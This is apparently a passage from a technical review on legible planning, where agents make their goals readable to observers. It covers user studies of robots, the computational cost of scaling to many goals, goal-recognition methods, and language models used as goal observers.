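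They compared the policy with optimal behaviour and with a strategy called preemptive commitment, in which the robot first makes the forbidden action impossible, for example by closing the door to the room with the safe. Thirty people played the caretaker of a workspace and watched three simulated robots, one for each type of behaviour. They could stop a robot if they thought it might harm a valuable item. The table gives average ratings out of 7, followed by the share of people who stopped the robot.

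| Measure | Optimal | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| The robot made its goal clear | 5.20 | 5.03 | 5.67 |
| The robot is predictable | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| The robot intends damage | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

The differences in overall trust weren't significant (p = 0.127). Clarity ratings differed overall (p = 0.049), but no two behaviours differed significantly. But people found legible avoidance more predictable than either alternative and were less likely to think that the robot meant to cause damage.

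Rani and colleagues analysed ten ratings in this way, so one or two could have reached p < 0.05 by chance. With a threshold of 0.005 to allow for this, only the effects on two ratings remain, intended damage and whether people could predict the robot's next action. Rani and colleagues write that legible avoidance beat both alternatives on predictability. Its advantage over preemptive commitment is clear (p = 0.002), but the p-value they give for the comparison with optimal behaviour is 1.000. These predictability ratings are also people's impressions of their own understanding, since nobody was tested on the robot's goal or next move.

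Preemptive commitment gives the owner the strongest guarantee, because the robot can no longer reach the safe. Yet eight of the 30 people stopped the robot that used it, compared with two for legible avoidance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped it because its path took it closer to the valuable item before it had made the item safe. A planner that models only the observer's final belief would not account for this risk, because a worried person may step in before the signal is complete.

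## Scaling to many states, many goals and learned agents

People who watched the robots in Faria's mazes had to choose among six coloured areas. A warehouse robot might be heading for any of a thousand shelves, and an assembly robot might be building any of several million arrangements of the same parts. Whether a legible agent can cope depends on four costs:

- The observer model needs a set of Q-values for every candidate goal.
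- The belief has one entry per goal.
- A planner that tracks the belief searches a tree of possible histories.
- A learner with an observer in its reward has to update the belief after every move in training.

The table gives these for a maze of 75 by 75 cells. The agent can stay put or try to move in one of four directions, and a failed move leaves it in the same cell, so each step has up to nine possible combinations of action and result.

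| Cost | 10 goals | 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values to store | 281,250 | 28 million |
| Entries in the belief | 10 | 1,000 |
| Possible histories after ten moves | up to 3.5 billion | up to 3.5 billion |
| Action probabilities to look up in a million training moves | 10 million | 1 billion |

An ordinary computer can easily hold 28 million Q-values. The main obstacle to planning in this maze is the tree of histories, which is the same size whether there are ten goals or a thousand.

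The belief itself takes a lot of computing resources if the planner puts it on a grid, as Miura and colleagues do. It also grows if the observer can't always see the agent, as in Lepers and colleagues' mazes. With ten goals, a belief over every pair of goal and position would have 56,250 entries here.

### The PoLMDP against the legible MDP

The PoLMDP gets rid of the tree of histories but still needs Q-values for every goal. Faria and colleagues compared it with the legible MDP in two series of mazes. The first kept the maze at 25 by 25 cells and varied the number of goals from 3 to 10. The second varied the maze from 40 to 5,625 states, with 6 goals in every maze except the smallest, which had room for only 3. In each setting, they drew 250 pairs of a starting state and a goal, and gave each planner up to two hours per pair.

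The PoLMDP planner never failed, while the legible-MDP planner failed in 4% to 13% of cases in mazes of up to 100 states and in about 40% to 60% in most of the larger settings. The failure rates were in the same range when the number of goals varied, so the size of the maze seems to have mattered more. Larger mazes have longer routes, and every extra move multiplies the number of histories. Two random cells are about 7 moves apart on average in an open 10-by-10 grid, and about 17 in a 25-by-25 grid.

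The comparison of average solving times is biased in favour of the legible MDP. To have the same number of results in every setting, Faria and colleagues cut each one to 100 pairs by removing the failures and the slowest of the other runs. The averages therefore describe cases that were relatively easy for the legible MDP. If 60% of cases hit the two-hour limit, the true average is at least 1.2 hours and the median is over two hours, however quickly the planner solved the rest. This selection lowers the PoLMDP's average less, because its solver finds an action for every state and takes about as long whatever the starting point. The true gap in speed is therefore probably larger than reported, and the failure rates are better evidence of it.

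The same selection weakens the finding that the two methods produced similarly legible routes. That finding covers only cases the legible MDP could solve, and tracking the belief might have helped more in the others.

A PoLMDP designer can also reuse most of the computation. In a maze with six goals, the designer solves six ordinary MDPs for the Q-values and six for the legible policies, and these twelve solutions cover every pair of start and goal. A planner that searches over histories has to search again for each new start.

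### How much more evidence a long list needs

Adding goals makes the observer's task harder, but only slowly. Suppose there are G goals, all equally likely at first, and each action is twice as likely under the true goal as under any rival. After n actions, the belief in the true goal is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + G − 1)

The belief reaches 90% after 4 actions with 2 goals, 7 with 10 goals and 14 with 1,000. Going from 10 goals to 1,000 only doubles the number of actions. A robot crossing a warehouse makes far more than 14 moves.

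But the choice of reward matters more when the list of goals is long. With 1,000 goals, the first of these actions raises the belief from 0.001 to 0.002. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead would gain almost nothing from signalling if its reward were the belief itself. The log of the belief rises by 0.69, so a log reward gives the planner an incentive to start signalling.

The calculation relies on the optimistic assumption that one action can distinguish the true goal from all the others. For example, when the robot turns into aisle 7, an observer can rule out the shelves in other aisles but still can't tell which shelf in aisle 7 is the goal.

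### Goals made of parts

Lists of goals get very long when each goal is a combination or an ordering. A robot that packs 10 of 20 items has 184,756 possible goals, and one that stacks ten blocks in a particular order has 10!, or 3,628,800. At one second per order, solving the MDPs to compute the Q-values would take 42 days.

If all the blocks are equally easy to move, the planner can solve for one order and rename the blocks to get the solutions for the rest, because every order is a relabelling of every other. Few practical tasks are symmetrical enough for this shortcut.

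Goals similar to the true one are harder to deal with. Building a ten-block tower from blocks on a table takes 18 actions, and the agent has to start at the bottom. After the first five blocks are in place, the other five could still go in any of 120 orders. The observer can't tell the last two possible orders apart until the agent picks up the ninth block, on the fifteenth action. The agent could show the top of the tower earlier by building it separately, but would then have to take it apart, like the robot that spelled ASH before BASH.

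An experiment in goal recognition shows the same delay. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026), four agents formed two hidden teams of two. Each team stacked two, three or four of its seven blocks in a set order, which gives 1,092 possible goals per team. The recognition program had to infer both the teams and their goals from 7,154,784 combinations. It was right by the end of every run. But runs without random actions lasted only 7.0 steps on average, and the program identified the teams after 1.6 steps and both goals only after 6.4. This suggests that there may be little time left to act on a correct inference, although the agents weren't trying to be legible and each condition had only five runs.

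### One value function for all goals

With goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a designer can train one network that takes the goal as an input instead of training a separate policy for each goal. To get the Q-values for a rival goal, the designer feeds in that goal in place of the true one.

Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, trained one general policy for an observer in a maze of four rooms, where the goal could be any point. During training, the method relabels failed episodes as successes at reaching wherever the agent ended up, so the learner can learn from them too. The general policy became nearly optimal for all goals after about 2 million updates. A policy for a single goal took 200,000 to 300,000 updates with one random seed, but with another it still hadn't converged after 2 million. At the first seed's rate, the general policy takes less training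 than separate policies for more than seven to ten goals.

Small errors in the network matter more to a legible agent than to an ordinary one, which only has to rank its actions correctly. The legible agent's observer model compares exponentials of Q-values across goals. If every Q-value is off by at most ε, the log-odds between two goals can be off by as much as 4βε after a single action. At β = 1, an error of 0.17 could cancel the evidence from an action that was twice as likely under the true goal. In the two-route example, that error is about a sixth of the penalty for one step.

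Generalising across goals is also easier in a maze than in a puzzle. Neighbouring points in a room require similar behaviour, so learning to reach one helps the network reach those nearby. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses puzzles in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The number of presses needed doesn't rise steadily with the distance between states in the network's internal representation, so for these puzzles the method drops its distance-based value function and learns the values directly. The goal sets that most need a shared network may therefore be the hardest for it to learn.

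*ODGR* (2024) combines existing Q-tables instead of training a network. In an empty 8-by-8 grid, it built a table for a goal at (4,4) from tables for goals at (1,6), (6,1) and (6,6). The combined table sometimes ranked the wrong action first, so the method also widens the gap between each table's best actions and the others. This may be enough to recognise a goal, but a legible planner would have to choose β again, because larger differences between Q-values make the agent look more rational than the designer intended.

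### Leaving goals out or grouping them

A planner can also compare the true goal with a sample of rivals, but the sample may leave out close ones. If one of 999 rivals is easy to confuse with the true goal, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it, and without it the agent may not signal its goal. It would be safer to keep all the close rivals, such as those with the same best first moves as the true goal, and sample only the distant ones.

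Thomas and colleagues prune combinations without losing the best ones. One network scores each pair of team and goal by the log-probability of that team's actions, and a combination's score is the sum of its two teams' scores. For each way of dividing the agents into teams, no combination can score higher than the sum of the teams' best scores, so the program can skip the division if that sum is below the tenth-best score found so far. At the final step, the program built 10 complete combinations instead of 7.15 million, and its top ten matched those from an exhaustive search.

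But it ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast. Even the exhaustive version scored each separate team and goal just once per step, which made 13,104 scores, and reused them. Pruning removed only 39% to about half of these calculations, so most of the remaining work was scoring individual goals.

A legible agent needs the probability of its true goal, which depends on the total weight of all the rivals, so a list of the ten best combinations isn't enough. The additive scores also make this total easy to compute. If the priors are equal, the total over all 1,192,464 pairs of goals, for a given division into teams, is the product of two sums with 1,092 terms each. The total doesn't factor this way if one team's goal affects how the other behaves, for example because both need the same block.

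Hierarchies further reduce the number of goals the planner has to compare. If 1,000 shelves are arranged in 10 aisles, each with 10 bays of 10 shelves, the planner can compare ten aisles, then ten bays, then ten shelves. For the ten-block tower, it would compare ten candidates for the bottom block, nine for the next and so on, for a total of 54 candidates instead of 3.6 million. The planner would need Q-values for vague goals such as "some shelf in aisle 7", which make sense only if the goals in a group require similar behaviour at first. The experiments with legible planners described so far all used flat lists, so the gains from a hierarchy are untested.

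Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know the exact goal. A colleague in the warehouse may care only about the aisle. Similarly, the walkers in Goyal and colleagues' hallway did better when the robot signalled which side it would pass on instead of its destination. Reducing the list of goals to the distinctions that matter for the observer's decision is probably the easiest way to handle many goals, and it can also make the behaviour more useful.

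### Learned observers and changing policies

*GRAML* (2025) recognises goals without Q-values. It trains a network to turn each sequence of behaviour into a list of numbers, so that sequences leading to the same goal get lists that are close together. To add a goal, the designer supplies one sequence that leads to it. The observer picks the goal whose sequence is closest to the behaviour it has seen. A legible agent would have to turn these distances into probabilities, which requires another parameter like β.

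Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, learn a set of policy networks and compare observed behaviour with them. In continuous settings, their method outperformed earlier ones with much less computing and memory. It may still need more networks as the list of goals grows, so preparation can take longer even if each observation is quick to process. The method in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) takes no longer when there are more observations, but estimating its probabilities in advance takes longer when there are more goals.

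During training, the amount of computation depends on whether the observer's expectations change. If the observer expects ordinary behaviour, the designer can compute the Q-values once and keep them fixed, so each update needs only one look-up per goal. If the observer model instead calls a planner for every goal after every action, a million training actions with ten goals require solving 10 million planning problems. At one second each, that would take almost four months.

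Fixed Q-values work less well in a team that is still learning. Liu and colleagues point out that the PoLMDP needs the optimal policy for the current objective, which is hard to provide while every agent's policy is changing. The designer could recompute the Q-values at intervals, but 100 updates with 1,000 goals would require solving 100,000 MDPs. Between updates, the agent would use outdated values, which would affect the beliefs in the same way as network errors.

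### Robot policies and language models

The largest number of goals reported in a test of legible agents appears to be ten, in Faria and colleagues' 25-by-25 maze. Recent legible robot policies use much larger models but only two goals.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The designer can set how legible the path should be, from deliberately ambiguous to as clear as possible. The observer model places a bell curve around each goal and scores a position by how close it is to each goal, so each new goal adds only one curve. This takes much less computation than a set of Q-values, but it doesn't account for speed or obstacles.

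In a simulated three-dimensional task, a robot arm had to reach one of two blocks. At the clearest setting, its paths to one block scored 3.88 for distance from the other block, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy. These paths matched an earlier method that can only produce the clearest path. The arm always reached its target, but nobody tested whether people could tell from its movements which block it was heading for.

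*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* makes a robot's movements legible only when another object could be confused with the target. The method checks whether the other object is inside an ellipse around the path to the target. If so, it steers the model towards legible movements, and otherwise towards efficient ones. In simulation, when the objects were easy to confuse, the method scored 0.70 for distance from the wrong object, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary model, but its efficiency was 0.43 instead of 0.67. When the objects weren't easy to confuse, its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary model. The method also ran on a physical arm.

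Neither result shows what would happen with more goals. The second method's network takes a fixed number of goals as input, so the designer would have to retrain it to add a third object. Keeping away from the wrong object is also a poor proxy for legibility when there are several wrong objects, since moving away from one can bring the arm closer to another.

Language models have so far mostly served as the observer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a description of a planning task, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. Each blocks problem had about 20 candidate goals. The table compares the models' accuracy on these problems with that of a landmark-based program.

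| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0% | 2% | 23% |

The early scores overstate how well the language models identified the goal, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 named more than six goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3.

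Long plans were hard to interpret even when there were few possible goals. When shown every action and about seven goals, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, identified the right goal in 96% of delivery problems with 22 actions but in only 54% of dock-loading problems with 52. GPT-4o did no better on the blocks problems when it saw every action than when it saw a tenth of them. A planner that assumes a Bayesian observer would overestimate how much such a model learns from actions that clearly signal the goal.

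Language-model agents pose a different problem for legibility because their actions may not be good evidence of a stable goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can set up experiments, and if the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. A designer could still put each candidate goal in the prompt and compare how likely the model is to take a given action under each one. These likelihoods would replace the Q-values, but computing them would require querying the model once per goal for every action it considers.
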